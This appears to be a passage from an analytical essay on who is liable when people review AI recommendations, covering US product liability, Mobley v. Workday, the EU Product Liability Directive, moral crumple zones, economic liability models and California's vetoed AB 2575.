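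She may fail at the first step, because courts have often treated software as information or a service rather than a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother blamed a risk score that New Jersey judges used in pretrial release decisions for the release of a man accused of killing her son. A federal appeals court rejected the claim, holding that the score was not a product under New Jersey law because it offered information and recommendations and was not a tangible thing sold commercially. That precedent is worrying for the hip patient, although her case differs in that the hospital pays for its discharge tool.

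More recent rulings have been less favourable to developers. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies proceed to the extent that they concerned its app's design rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed. The hip patient would therefore have a stronger claim that the developer designed the tool without nursing notes than that "day 17" was bad advice.

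If the patient's claim is about warnings, the developer may invoke the learned-intermediary doctrine. Under this doctrine, makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices generally only have to warn the physician, who is supposed to weigh the risks for the patient. If courts extend it to discharge tools, a developer that told physicians about the missing notes would not have to tell patients as well. The doctrine doesn't excuse a developer that warned nobody, but the patient would still have to show that a warning would have made a difference. The developer could then use the hospital's heavy workload in its defense, arguing that a physician with eight minutes per file would not have read the warning.

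The doctrine fits the original insurer case less well, because the insurer's physician decides whether to pay for care rather than choosing treatment on the patient's behalf. The doctrine also concerns warnings, so it shouldn't defeat a claim that the design was defective.

Selbst reasonably worries that relying on product liability could let hospitals and other users shed their duty of care "by buying a fancier computer" and pointing to its manufacturer. That would be unfair where the physician had the notes and ignored them. But it isn't a reason to excuse the developer, since a court can hold both the physician and the developer liable for the same fall.

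### Contracts that move the loss

The developer's contract may also make the hospital bear the cost. Koppel and Kreda's *Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause* (2009) described contracts that passed liability for faulty medical software to the hospitals and clinicians using it. The justification was that clinicians are learned intermediaries who should notice the software's mistakes.

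Such a contract can determine who finally pays, although it does not bind the patient, who never signed it. Suppose the hospital settles with her for $400,000 and tries to recover the money from the developer. If the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's licence fee of $80,000, the hospital must bear at least $320,000 itself. If the hospital has also promised to indemnify the developer, it may have to cover whatever the patient wins directly from the developer.

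A hospital chain large enough to refuse such terms might also get a safer tool, because the developer would have more to lose from the tool's errors.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most important American case against a developer is about hiring discrimination, not physical injury. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

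Federal discrimination law applies to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency but let the agent theory proceed, as the law firm Seyfarth explained. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those of disparate impact, which allege that a practice disproportionately disadvantages a protected group, regardless of intent. Mobley therefore doesn't have to identify a careless engineer or a recruiter who should have spotted an error, so he avoids much of the difficulty that Selbst describes.

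Lin relied on the allegation that the software took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than only applying employers' criteria "in a rote way". Chang makes the same distinction in *Algorithm as Agent*, arguing that a company that scores applicants can be an employer's agent, while one that supplies a database with no scoring is only providing a tool.

An agent normally acts under someone else's control, so it is unclear how Workday can be an employer's agent when the employer can't see how its software reaches its results. Chang argues that the right to control is enough, even if an employer seldom uses it. Employers can turn features off, audit the outputs, override individual results or cancel the contract. An employer's power to override the tool therefore supports the claim that Workday is its agent, but the more the employer's recruiters decide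 for themselves, the harder it is to say that Workday rejected anyone.

The federal employment regulator withdrew its guidance on AI hiring tools in January 2025, and the Supreme Court had already told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. Chang argues that neither change affects Mobley's case, because the case rests on the ordinary legal meaning of "agent".

In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants to join a nationwide group claim for age discrimination. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In June 2026, she kept claims under California law in the case because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. The law firm FMG Law reports that she also let disability claims proceed on the theory that the software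 may use indirect signs of disability, such as gaps in employment.

Workday's latest filings rely heavily on human review. On 10 November 2026 it asked Lin to refuse to certify several classes that could include millions of applicants, and to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that because recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, a court would have to judge job by job whether it acted as an agent. If Lin agrees, few applicants could afford to sue alone, and human reviewers would have protected Workday even though no one had established what they reviewed.

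Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants for any job get rejection or silence. The useful comparison would be between older and younger applicants' success rates, with and without the feature. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data contained no ages, which is a serious problem for the plaintiffs. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

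### One directive withdrawn, another about to apply

The EU planned two laws on liability for AI but went ahead with only one. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The directive would have helped people whose claims depended on proving fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output.

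However, her physician's approval would probably have put the hip patient's case outside the proposed directive. The proposal's introductory text said there was no need to cover harm that followed from a human assessment when the AI had only supplied information or advice, because the harm could then be traced to a human act.

Some members of the European Parliament want the withdrawn proposal back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in an October 2026 debate, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents involving AI agents have intensified the debate. A law written mainly to address such agents could again overlook tools whose recommendations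 a person approves.

The surviving law is the new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, a point disputed in American law. The patient must prove that the tool was defective, that she was harmed, and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless.

Several provisions deal with problems that she would face in the United States:

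- Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence, and to present it in an understandable form.
- If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it, provided she shows that it is likely. The developer can then try to rebut the presumption.
- The developer's liability to her does not shrink because someone else, such as the physician, also contributed to the harm.
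- A contract between the developer and the hospital cannot limit what the developer owes her, though the two companies can still argue about who reimburses whom.

The third provision matters most for reviewed recommendations. In the American example, the developer paid $50,000 of the $500,000 because the jury blamed the physician and the hospital for the rest. Under the directive, the patient could claim the whole amount from the developer if the tool was defective. The developer could still argue that the tool was safe enough for its intended use because a physician was supposed to check its output. Courts will have to decide how carefully a developer may assume people will check, and the experiments on automation bias would be useful evidence.

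The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that businesses selling AI agents under their own brand are therefore liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money their customers lose. The packer in Rotterdam could not use the directive to recover her wages unless she had also suffered a covered harm, such as a medically recognised psychological injury. She could still bring claims under national rules on contracts and fault, which the directive leaves in place.

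Most member states have been slow to adopt the directive. By late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Another twelve had drafts, and those in Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were furthest along and on course for adoption in the autumn. Seven had taken only first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. A patient in a country that misses the deadline generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, so she would have to rely on older national law until her parliament acts.

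The new rules also apply only to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. A hospital that installed its discharge tool the year before may therefore keep using software that the old rules cover, unless the developer changes it substantially. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 still applies to "goods", and it is unclear whether that includes software supplied on its own.

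## Is it fair or useful to hold the reviewer responsible?

A court can order the hip patient's physician to pay damages, a medical board can suspend the physician's licence, and the hospital or insurer can fire the physician. Whether any of this is fair depends on what the physician knew and could control, since moral responsibility normally requires both knowledge and control. Aristotle excused acts done under compulsion or in ignorance, unless the person was to blame for not knowing.

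The insurer's physician seems to have a good excuse, because the screen didn't show the infection and eight minutes was too little time to look for it. But the physician knew that the screen showed only a date and a short summary, and signed anyway. Much of the disagreement about reviewers is over how much weight to give the decision to sign with that knowledge.

### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it often takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology's reputation. The title compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

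One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down as designed, and a relief valve opened to release pressure. The valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained out. A backup supply failed because its valves had stayed closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this.

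The operators had no direct gauge for the cooling water and had to infer its level from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but others contributed to it too. The designers had left out the gauge. The plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and they had workers test the valves in a way that saved time and money. Yet within two weeks a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish observes that "human error" in such reports generally means the operator's error, not the designer's.

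The missing gauge closely resembles the missing nursing notes, because in both cases someone else had decided what the operator or reviewer could see.

Official rules can assign blame before anything goes wrong. According to Elish, American aviation standards treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to recover the aircraft, only the pilot can be blamed under those standards. The FDA's exemption for decision-support software carries a similar risk, because once a developer has explained the software's recommendations well enough for a physician to check them, any error that gets through looks like the physician's fault.

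Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press and the plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have seen the fault, and that investigators had spent months on it before the public heard about the accidents. The hip patient's physician is easier to blame, because a summary on a screen makes it look as though the physician could have caught the error.

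Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how common the pattern is. She also writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside.

### Green's case against oversight requirements

Green (2022) goes further than Elish, arguing in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that requiring a reviewer can make matters worse. His argument has five steps, which rest on different kinds of support.

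| Step | Kind of claim | Green's support |
|---|---|---|
| Governments allow automated tools on condition that people oversee them | Empirical | A survey of 41 policy documents |
| People cannot reliably do this | Empirical | Experiments and field studies |
| The condition reassures officials and the public, so governments adopt flawed tools | Empirical, but hard to test | Examples, including a court case |
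| The condition moves blame from agency heads and developers to front-line staff | Partly empirical, partly a judgement about who deserves blame | Examples, including a wrongful arrest |
| Governments should stop relying on human oversight as their main safeguard | Moral and political | The four steps above |

Of the 41 documents, 20 restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress the human's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining the word precisely.

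Most of the argument depends on the second step, and the evidence for it is mixed. Many of the experiments described earlier support Green, and so do the results for the bail judges whose overrides were mostly no better than random. But the clinicians reading knee scans improved on their tool, and the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County often caught wrong scores, an exception that Green himself mentions. Both groups had information that their tool lacked. It would be fairer to say that people usually cannot oversee a tool when they have only its inputs and output to go on.

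For the third step, Green uses *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider the score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that this reasoning is circular. If the score must never change a sentence, there is no point in using it, and if it may, the court should have asked whether it was accurate and fair enough. This is a good criticism of the judgment, but it doesn't show that the court would have banned the score if judges had lacked discretion, which the third step requires.

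The example for the fourth step is the arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers' investigation, which the chief called "sloppy". The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. The chief had separately admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green considers the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers, because they chose to build and use it.

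It seems fair to blame the officers too, because they could have checked the match before arresting anyone. The hip patient's physician could not do a similar check from a billing summary. The problem in Detroit was that only the officers were blamed.

Green adds that even perfect reviewers would make it harder to hold agency leaders to account, because their oversight would legitimize tools that governments should not use at all. That may be right about mass surveillance, where the objection is to the tool's purpose. The argument is less persuasive for a discharge tool, because a hospital would have a better reason to use one if reviewers caught its mistakes.

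Wilson and colleagues take up Green's critique in their paper on "humanwashing". They add that the withdrawn AI Liability Directive had a gap for recommendations that a human reviewed, and that this gave companies a reason to say a human was in the loop without explaining what that person did.

Green does not want to leave decisions to machines either. He would make agencies justify a tool in public before using it.

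### What a signature commits a professional to

A defender of professional responsibility can appeal to Aristotle's exception. The physician did not know about the infection, but did know that the file contained too little to support a medical judgement. Other people take a signature to mean that someone qualified has looked at the file, and a professional who cannot honestly give that assurance has a duty to refuse. On this view, the physician was at fault for signing sixty files a day based on summaries, and the missed infection was one result.

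American aviation regulations also make the commanding pilot directly responsible for an aircraft and give that pilot final authority over how to fly it. Elish cites the rule as evidence that responsibility has stayed with pilots while control has moved to computers. But pilots have authority to match their responsibility. They can decline to take off if they distrust an instrument, while the insurer's physician is held responsible but doesn't have much authority of this kind.

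A duty to refuse is therefore fair only where refusing is a real option. Suppose a proper review takes 24 minutes. In an eight-hour day, the physician could review 20 files and send 40 back. If payment continues until somebody signs, the refusals protect those 40 patients and give the insurer a strong reason to hire more physicians. If payment stops anyway, or the insurer passes the files to a more compliant colleague, refusing eases the physician's conscience but does not protect the patients. If the insurer then dismisses the physician, few others will refuse.

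Unlike a model, a named reviewer is also someone the affected person can question. The hip patient's daughter can ask a physician which records they read and put the answer in an appeal. This is useful even if the physician did nothing wrong, since explaining a decision and being punished for it are separate parts of accountability. But the daughter will learn little if the physician can only repeat the tool's date. To tell her more, the physician must be able to get answers from the insurer and the developer.

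Simply excusing reviewers is also risky. In the hospital version of the case, the patient's easiest claim against the hospital depends on proving that its physician was negligent. A law that declared reviewers blameless would remove that claim without giving her one against the developer. Relatedly, Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable because machines cannot be. This is a good reason to decide who else will be held responsible before excusing the reviewer, but not to keep blaming a reviewer who had no chance of finding the error.

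### Responsibility higher up

Some financial regulators would hold people higher in the organisation responsible. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, think it more important to retain overall accountability. In June 2026 the Board sought comments on 12 "sound practices" to help senior managers adopt AI, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026).

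Holding executives responsible fits the principle of knowledge and control better than blaming the reviewer does. The executive in charge of the insurer's claims department can change the eight-minute limit, order an audit or cancel the tool's licence. The executive also set the workload, so cannot plausibly claim to be unaware of it.

British financial firms must already name senior managers who are accountable for particular parts of the business. But Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argues that AI exposes a gap in this accountability, and that recent findings on AI from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates firms' conduct, do little to clarify what it expects. Without clear expectations, an executive could claim to have acted reasonably by putting a reviewer in place, which would shift the blame back to the reviewer.

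### Does accountability make people more careful?

Blaming reviewers might still be worthwhile if it made them catch more errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students carried out a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems that the aid failed to flag and followed less of its bad advice. Making students answer for other things, such as speed, did not have the same benefit.

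An earlier experiment was less encouraging. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling professional pilots they would be accountable made no difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did double-check it more often and made fewer errors. That is a correlation, so more careful pilots may have been more likely to feel accountable. Professionals may also respond less than students to an experimenter's warning because they already expect to answer for their work.

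It also matters whom reviewers answer to. Lerner and Tetlock's review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) concluded that people think most self-critically when they know in advance that they must answer to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they don't know. When they know what the audience wants, they tend to provide it. NaviHealth's staff knew what their employer wanted, because they had a target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the tool's projection.

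These experiments are old and used simple aids, and the participants had other instruments to check. Accountability seems to encourage people to use the information they have, but the physician still would not have seen the infection on the screen.

### Sharing liability with users who lose concentration

Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, use a formal economic model to study how a legislator should divide liability between the developer of an AI system and its user. The user in their model both buys and operates the system.

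The system handles a share π of cases alone. The user must handle the remaining 1 − π, and each of those costs k in effort. The user's attention, m, falls as π rises, because people who seldom need to step in stop watching closely. Each case the user handles also causes an expected harm H(m), which is larger when attention is lower. If developing the system costs c(π), the total cost to society is:

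(1 − π)(k + H(m)) + c(π)

In the model, the user pays a share α of the harm and the developer pays the rest, 1 − α. Some users know that their attention lapses, while "naive" users do not. The developer has no competitors, and society is assumed to be better off when everyone uses the system.

If the developer sells to everyone, it invests too little in the system unless it pays for all the harm (α = 0). Naive users don't expect to cause harm, so they won't pay extra for a system that prevents it. But a developer that must pay for all the harm may raise its price until only the aware users buy, or abandon the product. Invented figures that fit the model's assumptions show both effects.

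| | No system | Basic system | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases the user handles | 100% | 60% | 20% |
| Effort per case handled | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Harm per case handled | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Development cost per potential user | 0 | 5 | 22 |
| Total cost to society per user | 50 | 38 | 35 |

When users bear all the harm, the developer makes a profit of 11 on the basic system and 10 on the better one, so it sells everyone the basic system. When the developer bears all the harm and half of users are naive, it profits most by selling everyone the better system, and the cost to society falls from 38 to 35. But if only a quarter are naive, it profits most by selling the basic system to the other three-quarters at a higher price. The naive quarter then have no system, and the cost to society rises to about 42.

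In the model so far, liability does not affect how attentive users are. In an extension, all users know their limits and can be more attentive by making more effort. Full user liability (α = 1) is then best because it gives users a strong reason to concentrate, and the developer still has a reason to improve the system because aware users will pay more for a safer one. Even then, liability increases attention less as the system improves, because users who rarely have to step in gain little from staying alert.

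### Users who trust a tool too much

The hip patient's tool only gives advice, which is the subject of a companion model. In *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (2025), Obidzinski and Oytana assume that the tool's prediction is right with probability q, but that the user may believe in a higher probability, q̃. When the tool's prediction favours a risky action, the user can make an effort to find out whether the action would be worthwhile even if the prediction were right. The chance that it would be is v, and acting on a wrong prediction costs a third party c. The user keeps making more effort until the cost of a little more equals its expected benefit to the user:

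α(1 − q̃)(1 − v)c

We find the best level of effort for society by replacing the physician's estimate of the tool's accuracy, q̃, with its true accuracy, q, and setting α to 1. Suppose the tool is right 90 percent of the time but the physician believes it is right 98 percent of the time. The physician expects errors in 2 percent of cases instead of 10 percent, so even full liability provides only a fifth of the proper incentive to check.

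If users judge the tool's accuracy correctly, full user liability gives the best possible result. If they overestimate it, moving some liability to the developer can reduce the total cost to society, SC, but only under certain conditions. A sufficient condition is that SC is still rising as the user's share reaches 100 percent:

dSC/dα > 0 at α = 1

The condition can fail because moving liability away from users also weakens their incentive to check, which was already too weak. The developer's response must make up for that. For example, users may overrate each improvement in accuracy, which leads the developer to overspend on accuracy to charge more. Giving the developer some liability reduces this overspending, and users check the slightly less accurate tool more.

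In both models, the argument for putting a lot of liability on the reviewer depends on the reviewer also choosing the tool. Someone who chooses the tool will pay more for a safe one and refuse a dangerous one, which gives the developer a reason to improve it. The insurer's physician does neither, so in the hip case the argument for "user" liability is mostly an argument for making the insurer liable.

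### A ceiling on penalties

An insurer or hospital might want to prove that its reviewers are more than decoration. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, models a firm that sells AI-assisted work and claims to have competent people ready to correct it. Customers cannot see whether this is true, and Bauer assumes that the firm can prove it only by promising to pay a sum, L, if the work fails. If v is the value at stake and θ is the chance that a customer can prove a failure, the promise must satisfy:

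v/θ ≤ L ≤ mv

The left side is the least that would fully compensate customers on average, given that they can't prove every failure. On the right, m is the largest multiple of the actual loss that courts will enforce. L also can't exceed what the firm and its insurers can pay.

Customers find it harder to prove a failure when the checker relies on the same underlying AI model as the tool, because the two make the same mistakes. If customers could otherwise prove 85 percent of failures, and shared mistakes reduce that by 40 percent, the share they can prove, θ, is 0.51, and the firm must promise to pay about twice the loss. If courts enforce payment of only the actual loss, m is 1, and no promise is large enough unless customers can prove every failure. A firm with excellent reviewers then cannot distinguish itself from one whose reviewers approve everything without checking.

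Bauer's main result is that the ceiling can depend on what people expect it to be. Since 2015, English courts have enforced an agreed penalty unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that real oversight could count as such an interest, but only in cases where a promise at the expected multiple would be enough to prove it. If F(m) is the share of such cases and λ is the most that courts will allow on top of the actual loss, the ceiling moves towards:

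D(m) = 1 + λF(m)

The ceiling settles where D(m) = m. It can always settle at m = 1, where courts enforce only compensation. Bauer sets λ at 3 for England, based on a case in which the courts accepted default interest at four times the standard rate. With that value, the ceiling can also settle at 4, and the tipping point is about 1.77. If insurers withdraw cover for long enough, and firms can no longer pay 1.77 times the loss, the ceiling can fall to 1 and stay there even after the cover returns. American contract law allows nothing beyond compensation, so its ceiling in the model is always 1.

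This argument is conditional. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, knows of no court that has recognised oversight as a legitimate interest, and the figures are calibrated from legal sources, not estimated from data. Firms could also avoid much of the problem by drafting the payment as an ordinary contractual obligation, not a penalty. The first inequality is the useful part for judging the reviewer's responsibility. Only an organisation with capital or insurance could promise to pay twice the loss on sixty files a day, so personal penalties on a physician are a poor substitute for the insurer's own promise.

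### Choosing the safer mistake

Penalties can also lead reviewers to protect themselves. Suppose a physician thinks that there is a probability p that the tool is wrong. Approving a wrong recommendation would bring personal blame of A, and rejecting a right one would bring blame of R. A physician who cared only about blame would overrule the tool when:

p > R/(R + A)

If wrongly accepting the tool's recommendation and wrongly rejecting it bring equal blame, the physician overrules the tool when it is more likely wrong than right. If wrongly rejecting it brings four times as much blame, the physician must be more than 80 percent sure the tool is wrong before overruling it. A physician who thinks it 60 percent likely that the hip patient is going home too early would therefore approve the discharge date. Raising both penalties by the same factor doesn't change this decision, because the threshold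 depends only on their ratio.

Several features of reviewers' work raise R compared with A. Green notes that Allegheny County has required written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides. The mock jurors described earlier were more lenient towards a physician who followed a tool's advice to give standard care. Dai and Singh (2023), cited by Obidzinski and Oytana, have modelled physicians who know that an AI's recommendation may affect whether a court finds them negligent.

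Reviewers can also protect themselves by overruling the tool. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often reject a recommendation to release a defendant and order detention instead. A judge's mistake is visible when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a detained defendant would have stayed out of trouble. The studies do not prove that fear of blame explains the judges' choices, but the formula predicts this pattern when wrongly approving a release brings much more blame than wrongly refusing one.

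A medical board could avoid encouraging either kind of self-protection by judging the review itself, based on whether the physician read the available records, asked for missing ones, and sent back files they could not assess. It would have to apply the same test to approvals and overrides, including those that turned out well. Otherwise the physician would still have reason to choose whichever mistake was less likely to be discovered.

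## What would make developers answer for their tools' recommendations?

One way to make developers answer for a tool is to change who pays when its advice contributes to an injury. Another is to keep the tool out of use until somebody shows that reviewers can catch its mistakes. California legislators mainly tried the first approach in AB 2575, a bill by Assembly Member Liz Ortega. Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026, the same day he signed SB 947 and AB 1979.

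### AB 2575 and the failure to override

When a physician approves a bad recommendation, the developer can argue that the approval was a superseding cause, which would end the developer's liability. The California Legislature's *AB 2575* (2026) would have barred anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed a clinical decision-support tool from arguing that a health worker's failure to override it cut off their liability. The bill's June text left other defences open, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

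Suppose a California jury awards the hip patient $300,000 for financial losses such as nursing care and $200,000 for pain. As before, it puts 70 percent of the fault on the physician, 20 percent on the hospital and 10 percent on the developer. If the physician's approval was a superseding cause, the developer pays nothing. Otherwise, the developer owes 10 percent of the award for pain, or $20,000. California also generally lets a patient collect all her financial losses from any defendant at fault, so the developer might have to pay another $300,000 and then try to recover most of it from the physician and hospital.

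The rule would also have helped in claims against hospitals. Without the rule, a hospital accused of choosing a bad tool could argue that a physician working there as an independent contractor should have overruled the tool.

AB 2575 would not have created a new claim, though, so the patient would still have had to prove that the developer was careless or that its product was defective. Courts should often reject the superseding-cause defence even without such a law. The bill's main benefit would have been certainty, because a lawyer deciding whether to take her case would have had one less defence to worry about.

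Developers might also have found a way around the rule. *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) mentions an Alabama wrongful-death case about a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Under AB 2575, a developer could have tried to use such an agreement as evidence that it owed the patient no duty, which is a different argument from superseding cause.

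The rule is hardest to defend when the physician knew better. Suppose the developer had clearly warned that its tool ignored nursing notes, and the physician had read about the infection and discharged the patient anyway. Making the developer pay part of the damages seems harsh, but the jury could still find it blameless or assign the physician 95 percent of the fault. With that split, the developer would bear a large loss only if it could not recover the physician's share, which is less likely because most physicians carry insurance.

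### What clinicians could have asked for

From July 2027, health facilities, clinics and physicians' practices would have had to keep an inventory of their decision-support tools, update it at least once a year, and show it on request to anyone who used the tools or saw their output. Staff could also have asked for information on each tool:

- its developer, and what kind of output it produces;
- the patients and users it is meant for, and its intended role in decisions;
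- its known risks and limitations, and uses to avoid;
- a summary of how it generates its output;
- a summary of the training data or research behind it, including known biases;
- summaries of how the developer validated it and how well it performs.

Employers would have had to tell these staff, on hiring them and every year afterwards, that they could ask for the inventory.

The June amendments weakened the bill, which had required hospitals to give staff this information without being asked, at least 90 days before a new tool went into use, and to include a list of the tool's inputs. In the hip case, that list would have been the most useful item, because it would have shown that the tool used billing codes but not nursing notes. A summary of the tool's limitations might have revealed this too, but only to a physician who thought to ask for it.

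The bill placed these duties on hospitals and did not require developers to supply the answers. This helps explain why the University of California, which runs several large hospitals, expected to spend about $30 million a year on compliance, according to the California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026), an analysis of the April version. Most of the money would have gone on auditing its tools and getting proprietary details about each one from outside companies. The June version asked mostly for summaries and should have cost less. Still, it would be cheaper for each developer to write the document once than for every hospital to seek the information itself. SB 503 requires something like this, but only for tools with a recognised risk of bias.

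AB 2575 would also have forbidden employers to retaliate against workers in direct patient care "based solely on" their overriding a tool or relying on it. A worker could have complained to the Labor Commissioner. But the word "solely" could let an employer evade the ban by citing another reason. If the hospital physician needs an extra 24 minutes to overrule a discharge date, a manager could discipline the physician for working slowly without mentioning the override.

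### Nurses, hospitals and the veto

The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill with the state's federation of labour unions. In *A.B. 2575* (2026), the association argued that employers increasingly require staff to use error-prone tools that staff cannot independently evaluate or easily override. When such a tool contributes to an injury, the developer and the hospital can try to shift responsibility to the worker in the loop.

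The union also warned that developers were seeking legal protection, and cited the RISE Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025. That bill is nearly the reverse of AB 2575. A physician's or other professional's use of a tool for a client would protect the developer from many civil claims, provided that the developer publishes certain technical information.

A coalition of hospitals, physicians, health plans and life-science companies opposed AB 2575. Its August letter, the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), said the bill would give health workers "unrestrained authority" to override a tool without review or supervision. It also said hospitals would risk liability if they responded to a clinician's bad override with discipline or peer review, in which clinicians assess a colleague's work. The coalition objected that the disclosure categories treated every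 tool as a modern AI model, which would create useless paperwork for older software, and that safety-net hospitals could least afford the cost. TechNet and two other groups had argued in the spring that the bill's definitions could cover scheduling and note-taking software.

The claim about unrestrained authority is overstated, at least for the June text, which preserved workers' duty to meet the standard of care. The concern about peer review is more serious. Suppose a nurse dismisses a correct sepsis alert and the patient nearly dies. If the hospital disciplines the nurse, the nurse could say it was only for the override, while the hospital could say it was for poor care. To settle the dispute, the Labor Commissioner would have to decide whether dismissing the alert was sound medicine.

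Newsom raised this objection in his veto message, writing, according to Nonalgorithmic, that the bill would have the Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards that are beyond the office's expertise. He did not discuss the liability provision in the message. That does not mean he supported it, but legislators could reintroduce it on its own without facing the objection he gave. They could also have a medical board or an independent clinical panel advise the Commissioner on whether an override was reasonable.

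The hospitals' letter does not mention superseding cause either, but it says that California's health professionals "retain full oversight and responsibility", which a developer could quote in its own defence.

### The American Medical Association's framework

The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest physicians' organisation, wants new laws that would move liability away from its members. A 2018 AMA policy only called for exploring legal issues such as liability. In later comments on the White House's AI Action Plan, the AMA supported limiting physicians' liability for AI errors and said that concern about liability made them hesitate to adopt the tools.

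In October 2026 it published an issue brief that gives physicians, developers and the organisations deploying clinical AI distinct responsibilities. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports its argument that physicians should not be expected to stand between a tool and harm to patients when much of the tool's development and deployment is outside their control. Two weeks later, according to Bettelheim and Owens, the AMA called for federal and state laws that would:

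- protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient;
- require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance;
- hold hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors responsible when they require the use of a particular product and its errors cause harm.

In one of the AMA's examples, a tool gives a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, and the physician may be unable to verify the inputs. The hip patient's physician is in much the same position.

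A liable developer may not have enough money to compensate patients, a problem that AB 2575 did not address but compulsory insurance would. Suppose a start-up with $1 million in assets releases a faulty update that injures 30 patients, each of whom wins $400,000. It owes $12 million, so each patient would receive about $33,000. An insurer could pay the rest, and would have a reason to inspect the company's testing before setting a premium. But insurers have little claims history for these products, so they might charge small developers more than those developers can afford, or exclude the errors that patients need covered.

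The protection for physicians is more doubtful because it depends on using the tool "as intended", and the developer has a large say in what that means. If the instructions tell users to verify every output against the full patient record, a physician with eight minutes per file has probably not followed them, and the developer could blame the physician as it does now. But a generous reading of "as intended" could protect a physician who had the nursing notes open and ignored them.

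Protecting the physician could also deprive the patient of her easiest claim against the hospital. The AMA's proposal partly makes up for this by holding the hospital responsible when it requires a tool. But if the hospital only offers the tool, and physicians use it because everyone else does, she might have to rely on a claim against the developer. A sensible compromise would protect physicians who can show that they checked the information available to them, and keep the hospital liable for the conditions in which they worked.

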